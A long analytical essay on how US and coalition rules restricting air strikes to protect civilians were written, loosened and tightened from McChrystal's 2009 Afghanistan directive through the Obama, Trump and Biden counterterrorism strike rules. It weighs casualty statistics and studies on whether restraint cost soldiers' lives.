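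Officers in Britain's Royal Air Force, the second-largest provider of air power in Afghanistan, said that McChrystal had brought the coalition into line with strict procedures they had long followed, according to AIN's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009). The RAF had therefore been keeping tighter limits than the Americans while fighting the same enemy, and it had less to change.

### Why a general would give up targets

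Suppose four gunmen are firing at a platoon from a house with a family inside. Bombing the house would end the fight that afternoon. If the bomb also kills the family, their relatives may join the Taliban, and neighbours who used to warn patrols about buried bombs may stop. The platoon would then have killed four fighters and made its own district more dangerous. If the platoon withdraws instead, the gunmen escape and may attack again the next day, but the village has no new reason to help them.

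McChrystal thought the second outcome was usually better, because he believed the Taliban could replace their losses almost indefinitely. He accepted that restraint would put some of his soldiers at risk, but argued that an alienated population would endanger them far more. In ISAF's *Commander's Initial Assessment* (2009), his report to Gates eight weeks later, he wrote that the insurgents could not win militarily, "but we can defeat ourselves". He said his force was so preoccupied with protecting itself that it had cut itself off from the people it was there to protect.

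In the previous section's terms, McChrystal was claiming that *s*, the benefit of restraint whatever the enemy does, was larger than the military cost *c*. He did not need the Taliban to reciprocate, and he even had a reason to be stricter because they did not. A coalition spokesman told the Pulitzer Center that the Taliban deliberately staged attacks that would lead to civilian deaths. If that was so, bombing an occupied house gave them what they wanted. The same tactic also raised *c*, since fighters who know that aircraft will not hit a house have a good reason to fight from one.

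The directive's argument depends on whether civilian deaths strengthened the Taliban, but it contains no evidence that they did. General David Petraeus, who later commanded the force, and Christopher Kolenda argued in a 2016 article reproduced by the ICRC that harm to civilians had played a significant part in the insurgency's growth, though Petraeus was partly defending a policy he had continued. Reporting by the Los Angeles Times gives a reason for doubt. A chicken vendor in Kandahar who had just lost four relatives in an insurgent bombing blamed neither side in particular, and the paper reported that many Afghans had stopped distinguishing between deaths caused by the Taliban and by foreign troops. Among them, killing fewer civilians would have earned the foreign troops less credit than McChrystal hoped.

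### The first eight weeks, and then Kunduz

NATO counted 19 civilian deaths caused by its forces from the beginning of July to 27 August 2009, down 87 per cent from 151 in roughly the same period of 2008, the Los Angeles Times reported. The UN could not corroborate the figures at the time, but the monthly tables that UNAMA published later also show an 87 per cent fall, from 322 deaths in July and August 2008 to 42 in the same months of 2009. UNAMA's figures cover deaths attributed to all pro-government forces, including the Afghan army and police.

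The comparison covers only eight weeks, and its 2008 baseline was unusually deadly. Pro-government forces killed 203 civilians in August 2008, the month of the Azizabad airstrike and their highest monthly total that year. NATO's 2009 count also ended eight days before a single strike killed nearly four times as many civilians as that count had recorded.

On 3 September Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in the northern province of Kunduz, got them stuck in a river bed and invited villagers to take the fuel. Early on 4 September a US F-15E bombed the tankers at the request of the German forces responsible for the area. The fire made many bodies unrecognisable. UNAMA concluded that 74 civilians had died, including many children. Its figure includes an Afghan journalist who was captured at the scene and died in a later rescue attempt.

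The death toll alone does not settle whether the strike broke the directive. The strictest clause covered residential compounds, so it did not apply to a river bed. The wider instruction to limit force in places "likely to produce civilian casualties" did apply if the officers should have known that villagers were there. UNAMA thought the presence of many civilians should have been apparent. In the ruling excerpted in the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck*, however, a German court held that the German commander had taken all feasible steps to check and could not have recognised that civilians were present.

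The court also held that the coalition's rules of engagement were irrelevant to claims for compensation, so it judged the strike by the law, not by McChrystal's stricter order. Self-defence is a weak justification under either version of the directive. Some feared that the Taliban would use the tankers as huge bombs, but the tankers were stuck.

McChrystal visited the site the next day, and his command set up two investigative teams. UNAMA repeatedly asked for an unclassified version of the findings and for the video footage, but received neither. The strongest response to Kunduz was the resignation of several senior German officials after it emerged that they had withheld information about civilian casualties. Outsiders got no official verdict on whether anyone had disobeyed the directive. This is a weakness of a limit that exists only as a commander's policy, because the commander also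 decides who learns whether his troops followed it.

The directive dealt mainly with houses and gave little protection to civilians in the open, such as those killed at Kunduz. In another such strike, on 28 July, a helicopter chased Taliban fighters on a motorcycle into an orchard in Zabul province and killed six people working there.

### Civilian deaths from 2008 to 2010

The annual figures cover a longer period and separate air attacks from other causes. The 2008 and 2009 figures come from UNAMA. The 2010 figures come from UNAMA's *Parties to Afghan conflict should escalate protection of civilians in 2011* and, for air attacks, from PeaceWomen's *Afghanistan Annual Report on the Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, a summary of the UN's report. The "other causes" row and the unattributed deaths for 2008 and 2010 were calculated by subtraction.

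| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |
| By insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
| By pro-government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| of these, air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| of these, other causes | 276 | 237 | 269 |
| Not attributed | 130 | 186 | 257 |

Deaths caused by pro-government forces fell by 388 over the two years, with air attacks accounting for 381 of these. Deaths from all other causes, including night raids and checkpoint shootings, hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if the limits on air strikes, the directive's most restrictive part, were working. A general improvement in care or luck would probably have reduced deaths from the other causes too.

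The timing also suggests that the directive reduced civilian deaths. In the first half of 2009, under McKiernan's directives, pro-government forces killed 312 civilians, 13 per cent more than in the same months of 2008. In the second half they killed 284, 49 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Without Azizabad and Kunduz, the second-half fall is about 55 per cent. Fighting had increased, so a lull in combat does not explain the drop. Ground troops reported 670 clashes in August 2009, up from 485 a year earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

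But 284 is only 9 per cent below the 312 deaths of the previous six months. Comparing the same season in each year is fairer, because fighting usually slackened in winter, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the high death toll in the summer of 2008. Either way, a few disasters account for much of the totals. UNAMA recorded 65 air attacks that killed civilians in 2009, and two of them, Farah and Kunduz, caused 138 of the 359 deaths. One such strike more or fewer would have changed the year's result considerably.

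Some of the improvement in 2009 had causes other than McChrystal's order. Of the 98 civilians killed in searches and raids that year, 73 died before the end of April, two months before he signed it.

The arrival of more troops also makes the directive's effect harder to isolate, because it could have raised or lowered civilian deaths. More soldiers in Taliban areas meant more fighting and more occasions to call for aircraft. But McKiernan had relied on air power because he was short of soldiers, so reinforcements might have reduced air strikes even without a new directive. The second year's fall is harder to attribute to the directive than the first, because the United States had sent more than 30,000 additional troops by about the middle of 2010 and Petraeus revised the order that August. UNAMA credited the directive with the drop in deaths from air attacks in 2009, but it listed the change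 of command and a clearer command structure among the reasons for the wider improvement.

Crews may not have dropped fewer bombs. A coalition spokesman estimated that the share of major clashes involving close air support had fallen from 30–40 per cent to about 10 per cent. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that munitions released rose from 437 in June 2009 to 660 in October. It also reports that under one per cent of missions in October released any weapon, which is difficult to reconcile with 660 munitions. If the munitions count is right, crews were killing fewer civilians mostly by choosing different places to bomb.

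The counts have gaps. Strikes often happened in remote places, and families buried the dead quickly. UNAMA warns that it may have missed deaths. It also did not separate deaths caused by foreign troops from those caused by Afghan forces. These problems existed in all three years, so they affect the totals more than the trend.

Afghan civilians as a whole did not become safer, because the number killed by insurgents rose by 41 per cent in 2009 and by another 28 per cent in 2010. In July 2009, the same month as McChrystal's directive, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar issued a code telling his fighters to avoid civilian casualties and to keep suicide attacks for important targets. UNAMA could not tell whether anyone enforced it.

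## The backlash against the directive and the revision of August 2010

In his directive, McChrystal asked soldiers to accept more danger in a fight to help the war effort as a whole. Within ten weeks, people were blaming it for American deaths. After McChrystal lost his command in June 2010, General David Petraeus replaced the directive, but he kept its limits on air strikes and tightened some of them. The main gain for the troops was that Petraeus forbade his subordinates to add restrictions of their own.

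### Ganjgal, 8 September 2009

Before dawn on 8 September 2009, Afghan soldiers and border police walked up a valley towards Ganjgal, a village in Kunar province near the Pakistani border. US Army and Marine trainers went with them, including Captain William Swenson, who advised the border police. Swenson told Army News Service that an adviser could influence the Afghans but not openly lead them. Advisory teams had no aircraft or artillery of their own and usually carried light weapons. *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010), a commentary on a military website, argues that this made them more dependent on fire support from other units than any other troops were.

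Insurgents ambushed the column, and Swenson and other trainers called for artillery and aircraft. A fire support sergeant acted early to help them. Guns fired four salvoes in the first minutes, but officers refused all later requests for fire, according to *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010). *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) describes two hours of repeated calls that went unheeded. The battle killed five Americans, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter.

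Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter who was with the patrol, wrote that commanders had cited the new rules on civilian casualties when they refused, although the trainers had told them they were not near the village. His report made the accusation public months before the Army released its findings in February 2010.

Those findings blamed the battalion's leaders. Senior officers were absent at key moments, and the officers in the command post failed to "competently track the battle and synchronize efforts". Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops* reports that three officers of the 10th Mountain Division received official reprimands. Before the battle, the right people took no part in planning fire and air support, according to the official summary, DVIDS's *Ganjgal investigation findings released*. Kolenda and colleagues add that planners had given the operation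 a low priority and assigned the aircraft to another operation. When the ambush began, the command post did not reassign the aircraft. Officers may also have feared hitting their own side.

Christopher Kolenda and colleagues overstate the case when they say the investigation "clearly showed" that restrictive rules did not cause the losses. Planning was bad and leaders were absent, but an officer may also have hesitated because of the directive, and Swenson complained to the investigators that people in a command post had second-guessed him. Kolenda also had a personal interest in that conclusion, since he had drafted McChrystal's counterinsurgency guidance.

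The directive allowed fire in self-defence when nothing else would work, so any officer who cited it to refuse fire support to a trapped patrol had probably misapplied it. That is a defence of the directive's wording, but it did not help the men in the valley. If a rule makes nervous officers refuse fire that it permits, those refusals count against the rule.

### Complaints, Congress and a medal for restraint

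Similar stories followed. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) includes one that a US Army Ranger officer told Joseph Felter. Another company in the officer's battalion came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one Ranger was badly wounded. The platoon fired grenades, machine guns and a recoilless rifle, but the walls were too thick. Its superiors refused its request for a missile from an Apache helicopter overhead and told it to withdraw. The officer said such missions were the hardest to explain to the men, who felt they did not always have support. Felter had led the coalition's counterinsurgency advisory team, which promoted restraint, so he had little reason to exaggerate complaints about it.

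Allies complained too. A senior British sergeant in Sangin, in Helmand province, agreed that the coalition had killed too many civilians but said his men were being shot at and could not shoot back. In the spring of 2010, an American officer said the force was "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory". Felter and Shapiro quote both remarks, which first appeared in newspapers.

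Some families made the same case at home. John Bernard, a retired Marine whose son Joshua was killed in Helmand in August 2009, campaigned against the rules and complained to members of Congress from Maine. Conservative commentators also criticized the rules. A Townhall column accused McChrystal of building "potentially fatal hesitation" into the force and dismissed civilian casualties as a "trumped-up" problem.

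McChrystal's headquarters called the behaviour it wanted "courageous restraint", and Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for it. The advisory team supported recognising such conduct, arguing that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". Armies had traditionally rewarded aggression and trained soldiers for it. The proposal never won wide support within the coalition, and critics found it easy to attack.

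There was a reasonable argument for restraint. In January 2010 a crowd in Garmsir district, enraged by a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw rocks and bricks at men of the 2nd Battalion, 2nd Marines. Several Marines suffered concussions. Their rules would have allowed them to escalate, but none did, and the crowd went home after learning that the Taliban had planted the rumour. In the following months the battalion was among the best in the country at finding buried bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were. Its commanders believed that good relations with Afghans were their best protection. One battalion's record can't establish that, but it shows how restraint might protect the soldiers who practise it.

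### What Petraeus changed

McChrystal left after *Rolling Stone* quoted his staff insulting senior American politicians, and his departure had little to do with the directive. But senators questioned Petraeus about the rules at his confirmation hearing, and he reviewed them after taking command on 4 July. He issued a new directive on 1 August. The Associated Press (2010) reported that it followed "widespread complaints from troops".

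The released text, which ISAF (2010) published with a list of changes, is stricter than the 2009 version in one respect. McChrystal had told commanders to limit strikes on houses and weigh the military gain against civilian deaths. Petraeus required the officer approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. If the officer could not tell, the directive forbade the strike except under two secret conditions concerning danger to coalition or Afghan forces. Officers could not assume that a ruined or previously bombed building was empty.

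Petraeus also wanted an Afghan unit on every operation and patrol. A commander who could not arrange this had to inform whoever approved the operation.

The August 2010 revision took a warmer tone towards the troops. McChrystal had asked them to accept more risk, while Petraeus described protecting civilians and using "all assets" to protect soldiers in trouble as a single moral imperative. Felter and Shapiro read this as ranking the two equally, whereas McChrystal had been willing in some conditions to put civilians first. The revision hardly changed the self-defence clause, however.

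Reports at the time disagreed about whether Petraeus's new directive tightened or loosened the limits on air strikes. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement* cites a *Time* article saying that he had expanded the ban on air strikes. APA's *Petraeus clarifies rules on Afghan air strikes* (2010), which relays a Reuters story, says the directive could make air strikes easier to use. US officials told Reuters that some troops had avoided calling for aircraft even when the rules allowed it.

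Both reports could be right because of one sentence near the start of the directive: "Subordinate commanders are not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval." The rules became looser in August 2010 for a platoon whose battalion had added its own conditions, but they may have become tighter for one that had been working under McChrystal's text alone.

### How rules grow stricter on the way down

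Petraeus's review had found that some of his subordinates were adding restrictions to the directive. He later told Kolenda and colleagues that the "layers of approval and second-guessing in some tactical units were excessive". Requests to strike a fleeting target went up the chain for approval, and the target was sometimes gone before the answer came back.

This is predictable when every level of command may tighten the rules and none may loosen them. Suppose the general's directive would permit 80 of every 100 strikes that troops request. If brigade, battalion and company each add a precaution that blocks a tenth of the strikes still allowed, only about 58 remain. Each precaution is small and defensible, but the general still believes that his rules allow 80 strikes, and the soldiers blame him for all 42 that are blocked, including the 22 blocked by his subordinates.

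The officers in between also have a personal reason to be cautious. A strike that kills a family brings an investigation and perhaps a protest from the Afghan president, while a refused strike usually goes unnoticed unless soldiers die, as they did at Ganjgal. One Ranger commander told Felter that his men understood the directive's purpose, but that a major reason they complied was fear of getting their unit into trouble with senior headquarters.

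In the *Rolling Stone* article that ended McChrystal's career, Michael Hastings described an extreme restriction on one platoon. He saw a card with instructions to patrol only where the platoon was reasonably certain it would not need to defend itself with lethal force. Hastings wrote that McChrystal had not intended this and that the rules had become distorted as they passed down the chain of command.

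Some of the pressure to loosen the rules in 2010 was therefore aimed at limits the general had never ordered. Petraeus could relieve that pressure without abandoning the limit on bombing houses. The ban also made it clearer who was responsible, since any further restriction now needed his approval.

### Allen's directive and the air strike figures

General John Allen took over in July 2011 and issued his own directive that November. In the text released by ISAF (2011), he tells troops to presume that every Afghan is a civilian, and every compound a civilian building, "until otherwise apparent". Allen aimed to eliminate civilian casualties caused by his force. He told commanders to investigate apparent breaches of the directive even when no civilian had been hurt. He also reaffirmed the right of self-defence, but the released parts do not repeat Petraeus's ban on added restrictions.

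Allen explicitly declined to judge his force by the Taliban's conduct. His directive says that Afghans and the rest of the world "rightly" held the coalition to a higher standard, and he did not ask the Taliban to accept the same limit.

Some commanders told Allen that such a directive might restrict them too much. He answered with data showing that most of the bombs and shells were landing in open country, where most of the fighting was, so a strict rule for populated places affected few strikes. Those few included the mistakes that reduced support for the coalition, and Allen said that in most of these situations troops had other ways to deal with the threat.

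Kolenda and colleagues compare the number of sorties on which aircraft released at least one weapon with the number of civilians killed from the air.

| Year | Commander | Sorties releasing a weapon | Civilians killed from the air | Sorties per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | McKiernan, then McChrystal | 2,050 | 359 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | McChrystal, then Petraeus | 2,517 | 171 | 14.7 |
| 2011 | Petraeus, then Allen | 2,678 | 187 | 14.3 |
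| 2012 | Allen | 1,975 | 126 | 15.7 |

In 2010 armed sorties of this kind rose by 23 per cent, while civilian deaths from air attacks fell by more than half. These figures are hard to reconcile with the complaint by Thomas McInerney, a retired Air Force general, that the rules had "handcuffed" the troops. But the number of American troops had roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, so an individual company may have received fewer strikes than before. The figures also exclude refused requests, which were what the soldiers complained about.

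Kolenda and colleagues write that civilian casualties kept falling after Petraeus banned the restrictions that units had added. But civilian deaths from air attacks rose slightly in 2011, along with the number of strikes, while the number of deaths per strike barely changed. This suggests that the added restrictions had protected few civilians, though nobody knows how many units had imposed them or how quickly those units stopped.

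Felter and Shapiro adjust for the amount of fighting differently. They divide the number of civilians coalition forces killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents, using the coalition's own records from January 2009 to January 2010. This rate fell from about 0.04 to 0.02. Civilian casualties caused by insurgents stayed at about 0.15 per incident, so the change was specific to the coalition. They attribute the fall to courageous restraint, but date its start to late May, after the Farah air strike and before McChrystal arrived, so the written directive can't explain why it began. Pressure from senior leaders may have mattered as much as the directive's wording.

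### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

Most of the research measures either the immediate danger of not dropping a bomb or the later attacks that restraint may prevent, but not both.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of later attacks. The researchers combined the coalition's records of combat incidents and civilian casualties from January 2009 to March 2010. The casualty data covered 4,077 people killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents, most of them caused by insurgents. The researchers compared districts where violence had followed similar trends before, to see whether attacks rose more where coalition forces had harmed civilians.

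They tested four explanations for a link:

- **Revenge:** people take up arms because the coalition has hurt their own relatives or neighbours. Attacks should rise slowly and stay local.
- **Recruitment:** news of civilian deaths angers people elsewhere too, so attacks should also rise in districts where nobody was hurt.
- **Information:** villagers stop telling the coalition where insurgents and bombs are. Attacks should rise quickly and soon fade. When insurgents kill civilians, the flow of information should improve.
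- **Capacity:** the strike that killed civilians also hit a valuable insurgent target, so attacks should fall for a while.

The Afghan data best fitted the explanation that civilian casualties provoked revenge. Violence rose over weeks, mostly where the harm had occurred, with no sign of a quick effect. The July 2010 version of the paper estimated that a typical coalition-caused incident, with two civilians killed or wounded, led to six additional clashes in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. PRI's *Afghanistan avoid civilian deaths both strategic and moral imperative* (2010) publicised that estimate on 4 August, the day ISAF released Petraeus's directive. The researchers later cut their estimate to one additional clash.

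The correction makes a large difference to the argument. UNAMA counted 65 air attacks that killed civilians in 2009, or about one for every 32 sorties that released a weapon. A commander who refused strikes at random would therefore have to turn down about 32 to prevent one such incident. If that also prevented six later attacks, the refusals might be worthwhile for the soldiers themselves, but if it prevented only one, they probably wouldn't be. But the directive was aimed at strikes on houses, where the danger to civilians was much higher, so the number of refusals for each incident prevented was presumably well below 32, though nobody has published the figure.

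The comparison between districts can also mislead, because a planned offensive can cause both civilian casualties and several weeks of heavier fighting. Matching districts by past violence does not remove this problem if the offensive is new.

Felter and Shapiro mention an April 2010 analysis by the coalition's advisory team, which found that attacks stayed higher for fourteen weeks after coalition forces killed civilians. The analysis is not independent support for the 2010 paper, because Radha Iyengar, who co-wrote the paper, presented the analysis to McChrystal, and Felter and Shapiro cite the paper as their source for it.

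In Iraq, by contrast, the 2010 paper found no lasting rise in violence after civilian casualties. Other work that Felter and Shapiro summarise found a brief rise of about two extra attacks in the average district over two weeks. Shaver and Shapiro's *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2016) found that tips to coalition forces in Iraq fell after those forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. In 2007 and early 2008, coalition forces received about 1.6 fewer tips across a province in the week after a typical incident in which they killed civilians. Restraint may therefore protect soldiers in different ways in different wars, and by amounts that are hard to predict.

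### Deaths among the troops

If going without bombs endangered coalition troops, their losses should reflect it. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a lessons-learned division of the Joint Staff, wrote the US military's 2010 *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* with Sarah Sewall of Harvard. Larry Lewis, an analyst with the division, drew on that study and later ones in its 2013 paper *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*. He calls the measures to protect Afghan civilians "a win-win", with no apparent harm to the mission and no apparent increase in friendly casualties, but gives no figures to support this. He also notes that reliable counts of civilian casualties began only in 2009, which makes it hard to compare the years before and after the directive.

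Lewis's account of why civilians died is more useful. The main cause in Afghanistan was misidentification, often by troops who thought they saw a threat and fired in self-defence. They might mistake a man digging beside a road for a bomber. Better optics, warning devices and more time to watch can prevent some of these deaths without denying troops fire support, and to that extent protecting civilians doesn't conflict with protecting soldiers. Lewis also reports that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties, which supports Petraeus's insistence on them.

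Kolenda and colleagues report that American deaths rose sharply during these years, but so did the number of troops, and roadside bombs caused much of the increase. In 2010 these bombs and suicide attacks killed 265 Americans, 60 per cent of all those killed by hostile fire. An air strike on a house would seldom have saved them. Kolenda and colleagues therefore compare deaths in ground fighting, where air support matters most, relative to the number of troops deployed. This rate was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, the year before the coalition's first tactical directive.

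That comparison leaves out the years in dispute. The same rate rose by 19 per cent from 2006 to its peak in 2010, when McChrystal's directive was in force for seven months of the year. It fell by 26 per cent the next year, according to Kolenda's *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (2016). A critic could say that soldiers died at the highest rate under McChrystal's rules and that Petraeus's ban on added restrictions saved lives. Kolenda plausibly attributes the high rate to newly arrived units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in 2009 and 2010, but the national figures fit both explanations.

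The calculation also uses year-end troop numbers. The force was growing in 2010, so the year-end number exceeds the average for the year and makes the death rate look lower than it was. The figures show that the limits caused no lasting rise in American deaths, but they can't rule out harm from the directive in its first year.

Another drawback, according to Felter and Shapiro, was that limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well as civilians, and the Taliban caused most civilian deaths. They think this probably contributed to the overall rise in civilian deaths in the directive's first year. But Kolenda and colleagues cite coalition data showing that insurgents launched fewer attacks within a kilometre of populated areas between January 2010 and October 2012. If the Taliban were exploiting the safety of villages, one would expect more attacks there.

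### A district average and a platoon under fire

Critics of restraint have a good reply to these statistics. A soldier pinned down by a machine gun is in danger from that gun, whatever the average risk in the district. Even if bombing the house it is firing from would cause one more attack somewhere in the district in the next six weeks, that attack may fall on another unit, perhaps after his own has gone home.

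Families who blamed a death on refused fire support could also be right even if the averages showed no effect. If bombs and suicide attacks caused 60 per cent of American deaths by hostile fire in 2010, about 177 of those deaths had other causes. If, to invent a number, refused fire support led to ten deaths that year, they would be less than 6 per cent of the 177. That is too few to see in a rate that rose by 19 per cent and then fell by 26 per cent for several reasons.

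This reply counts against telling soldiers that restraint carries no risk, but it does not show that commanders should drop the limit. A general is responsible for every platoon, including the one that will face the extra attack, and for Afghan civilians, who cannot radio for help. Felter and Shapiro concede that the danger is obvious to the people facing it, while the strategic benefit is far less convincing in the middle of a fight. McChrystal told Felter that the troops who accepted his reasoning were mostly those who had spent a long time in one area and got to know the people there.

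## Strike rules under Obama, Trump and Biden, 2013 to 2022

McChrystal, Petraeus and Allen wrote their directives as commanders of one war. In May 2013 President Barack Obama's White House issued limits on attempts to kill or capture terrorism suspects in countries such as Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, where the United States had no large force on the ground. Over the next nine years three presidents loosened, replaced and tightened those limits. Meanwhile commanders and a defence secretary changed the rules for the bigger air wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

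Officials loosened the rules by relabelling places so that the strictest rules no longer covered them, letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, rewriting the rules, and dropping a single condition. These changes came within a year of one another in 2016 and 2017, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise in civilian deaths that followed.

### Near certainty, but not everywhere

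The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) stayed secret until August 2016, when the government released a redacted copy, reportedly because the American Civil Liberties Union had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had already discussed its central standard, but the text gave more detail on when they could order a strike, according to PBS's *U.S. discloses conditions for lethal drone strikes*.

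Except in extraordinary circumstances, officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no reasonable alternative remained. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

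These rules were far stricter than the law of armed conflict. Requiring near certainty that no non-combatants would be harmed worked much like a casualty limit of zero. But the White House's definition of non-combatants excluded anyone the law allows troops to attack, so the protection depended on officials correctly judging who was a fighter.

The approval process was deliberately slow. Government lawyers reviewed each proposed target, intelligence analysts wrote an assessment, and the deputy heads of several departments discussed it. If the department heads then all agreed, the head of the agency proposing the strike could approve it after notifying the President, but could not delegate that decision. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the President decided. He could also approve a lawful strike that broke the rules, for example against someone who threatened another country's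 citizens.

The rules applied only outside "areas of active hostilities". In July 2016 the Obama administration said these areas included Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, according to the American Society of International Law. American aircraft dropped nearly all their bombs in those three countries that year, so most of the bombing was not covered by the strictest American limit on killing civilians.

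### Redrawing the map

"Area of active hostilities" is a label in American policy, not a category in the law of armed conflict. Suppose a drone crew is watching a farmhouse in Yemen where two lawful targets are staying with three relatives. Under the 2013 rules, the crew cannot strike while the relatives are there. Without amending those rules, the President can designate the province an area of active hostilities. A commander may then strike the next day if he judges that three deaths would not be excessive and his own rules allow it.

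Early in 2017, President Donald Trump designated parts of three Yemeni provinces as "areas of active hostilities". That March he did the same for parts of Somalia, for at least 180 days, after General Thomas Waldhauser, the head of US Africa Command, had asked for more flexibility and faster decisions there. Obama had applied the label in 2016 to the area around the Libyan city of Sirte during a campaign against the Islamic State. The battle ended and he withdrew the label by the time he left office, but the war in Somalia had no such obvious end.

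Africa Command carried out about 15 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. In Yemen, US forces made more than 120 strikes in 2017 but 36 in 2018, although nobody had restored the old rules. Looser rules let commanders strike more often, but commanders also need targets, aircraft and a reason to strike.

The official record is a poor guide to whether relabelling led to more civilian deaths. Africa Command acknowledged no civilian deaths in Somalia until April 2019, the month after Amnesty International published evidence that five strikes there had killed 14 civilians.

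### Faster approval in Iraq and Syria, and the Mosul strike

Iraq and Syria were already areas of active hostilities, so the main checks there were the casualty cut-off and the rank of the officer who had to approve a strike. In December 2016 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition against the Islamic State, relaxed the approval requirement. Advisers near the front in Mosul could now get air strikes without sending every request through a command centre in Baghdad. Iraqi troops had taken heavy losses in the first two months of the battle for the city and wanted air support faster. The loosening therefore began while Obama was still President, though many people later attributed it to Trump.

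Trump went further and gave the Pentagon "total authorization" to conduct raids and strikes without first asking the White House, according to *What Mattis' New Rules Of Engagement Mean For The War In Afghanistan* (Linehan, 2017). By October 2017 the arrangements differed from place to place, and a footnote in Trump's new rules mentioned "current, varied delegations of authority".

General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, told Congress in March 2017 that he had not relaxed the rules of engagement and had only let officers closer to the fighting make more decisions. That is accurate if "rules" means only the written standards for a lawful target, but giving those officers authority to approve strikes can let more strikes go ahead under the same standards.

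The strike that drew the most attention targeted two snipers in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. Iraqi special forces in the al-Jadida district had asked for help, and an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb on the house the snipers were using. The house collapsed on families sheltering on the lower floors. US investigators counted 101 dead in the house and four next door, and could not account for another 36 people whom residents reported missing.

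The investigators blamed the Islamic State's explosives for the collapse, saying a bomb of that size could not have brought the building down alone. Some survivors and neighbours said they had seen no such explosives. Clouds had kept surveillance aircraft from watching the house for two days, so the coalition had not seen the families arrive.

A general approved the Mosul strike, so it is weak evidence that junior officers killed more civilians once they could approve strikes. A more senior general in Baghdad would not have known about the families either. But a slower process might have given someone time to ask whether two snipers justified bombing a house in a district where the Iraqi government had told residents to stay home. Central Command's investigators treated the outcome as unforeseeable. They were right about the explosives, but the presence of families was much easier to foresee.

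### The rules of October 2017

In October 2017, Trump replaced the 2013 guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. President Joe Biden replaced that in 2022 with the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. The government has released all three documents with parts blacked out.

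| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules apply | Outside the US and areas of active hostilities | Anywhere abroad | Outside areas of active hostilities |
| Who may be a target | A person who poses a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | A lawful target in a group that is fighting the US or poses such a threat | A named member of an approved group who personally poses such a threat |
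| Who approves | Department heads if unanimous, otherwise the President | Officials approve a plan, which sets who may approve its operations | The President approves each name |
| Harm to non-combatants | Near certainty of none | Near certainty of none, unless the plan varies it | Near certainty of none, unless the President allows a variance |
| First report on a strike | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign | Within 48 hours |

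The biggest change in 2017 was in who could be targeted. Obama's officials had to show that a particular person threatened Americans, although they could also approve strikes on objects such as car bombs and explosives stores. Trump's officials had to show only that the person's group threatened Americans or was already fighting the United States. Even a driver or a guard could be targeted if the law allowed troops to attack him.

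Senior officials also stopped reviewing each named target. They approved a plan, which might cover "a persistent campaign of direct action", and the agency then chose targets within it. Each plan had to state how far down the chain of command officials could delegate approval. The President always had to agree if the plan covered a group he had not already approved, and in some other cases that remain secret.

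Much of the loosening of civilian protections under the 2017 rules was in secret plans, each of which could propose exceptions. The 2017 text itself looks almost as strict on civilians as the 2013 text it replaced. It said the United States would take "extraordinary measures to ensure with near certainty" that a strike would not hurt non-combatants. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that Biden's officials had found many exceptions when they reviewed the plans. Several plans kept near certainty for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

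Trump's rules covered more places than Obama's, because they applied "wherever" the United States carried out such operations abroad. In principle, this extended the near-certainty standard to Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria for the first time, but it probably changed little there. The plans could contain exceptions. The White House had also excluded strikes in defence of American units and foreign partner forces, and many strikes in Afghanistan supported Afghan troops under attack.

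Trump's officials justified the new rules by the spread of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and said they wanted to give departments more freedom to act. They wrote that, as a matter of policy, the United States often went further than the law required, and that its care "sets an example for other nations' use of force". They did not argue in the released text that the country had to give up restraint because terrorists showed none.

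### The proximity requirement in Afghanistan

Defense Secretary James Mattis removed a rule in Afghanistan that generally allowed American aircraft to strike the Taliban only near American forces or Afghan forces with American advisers. The rule had applied since NATO ended its combat mission there in 2014, and it did not mention civilians. A Taliban training camp thirty miles from the nearest adviser was a lawful target, but the rule generally barred strikes on it. Obama's government wanted the Afghan army to do the fighting, and the rule kept American aircraft in a supporting role. Obama had already loosened the restrictions in June 2016 by allowing more air support for ordinary Afghan army units.

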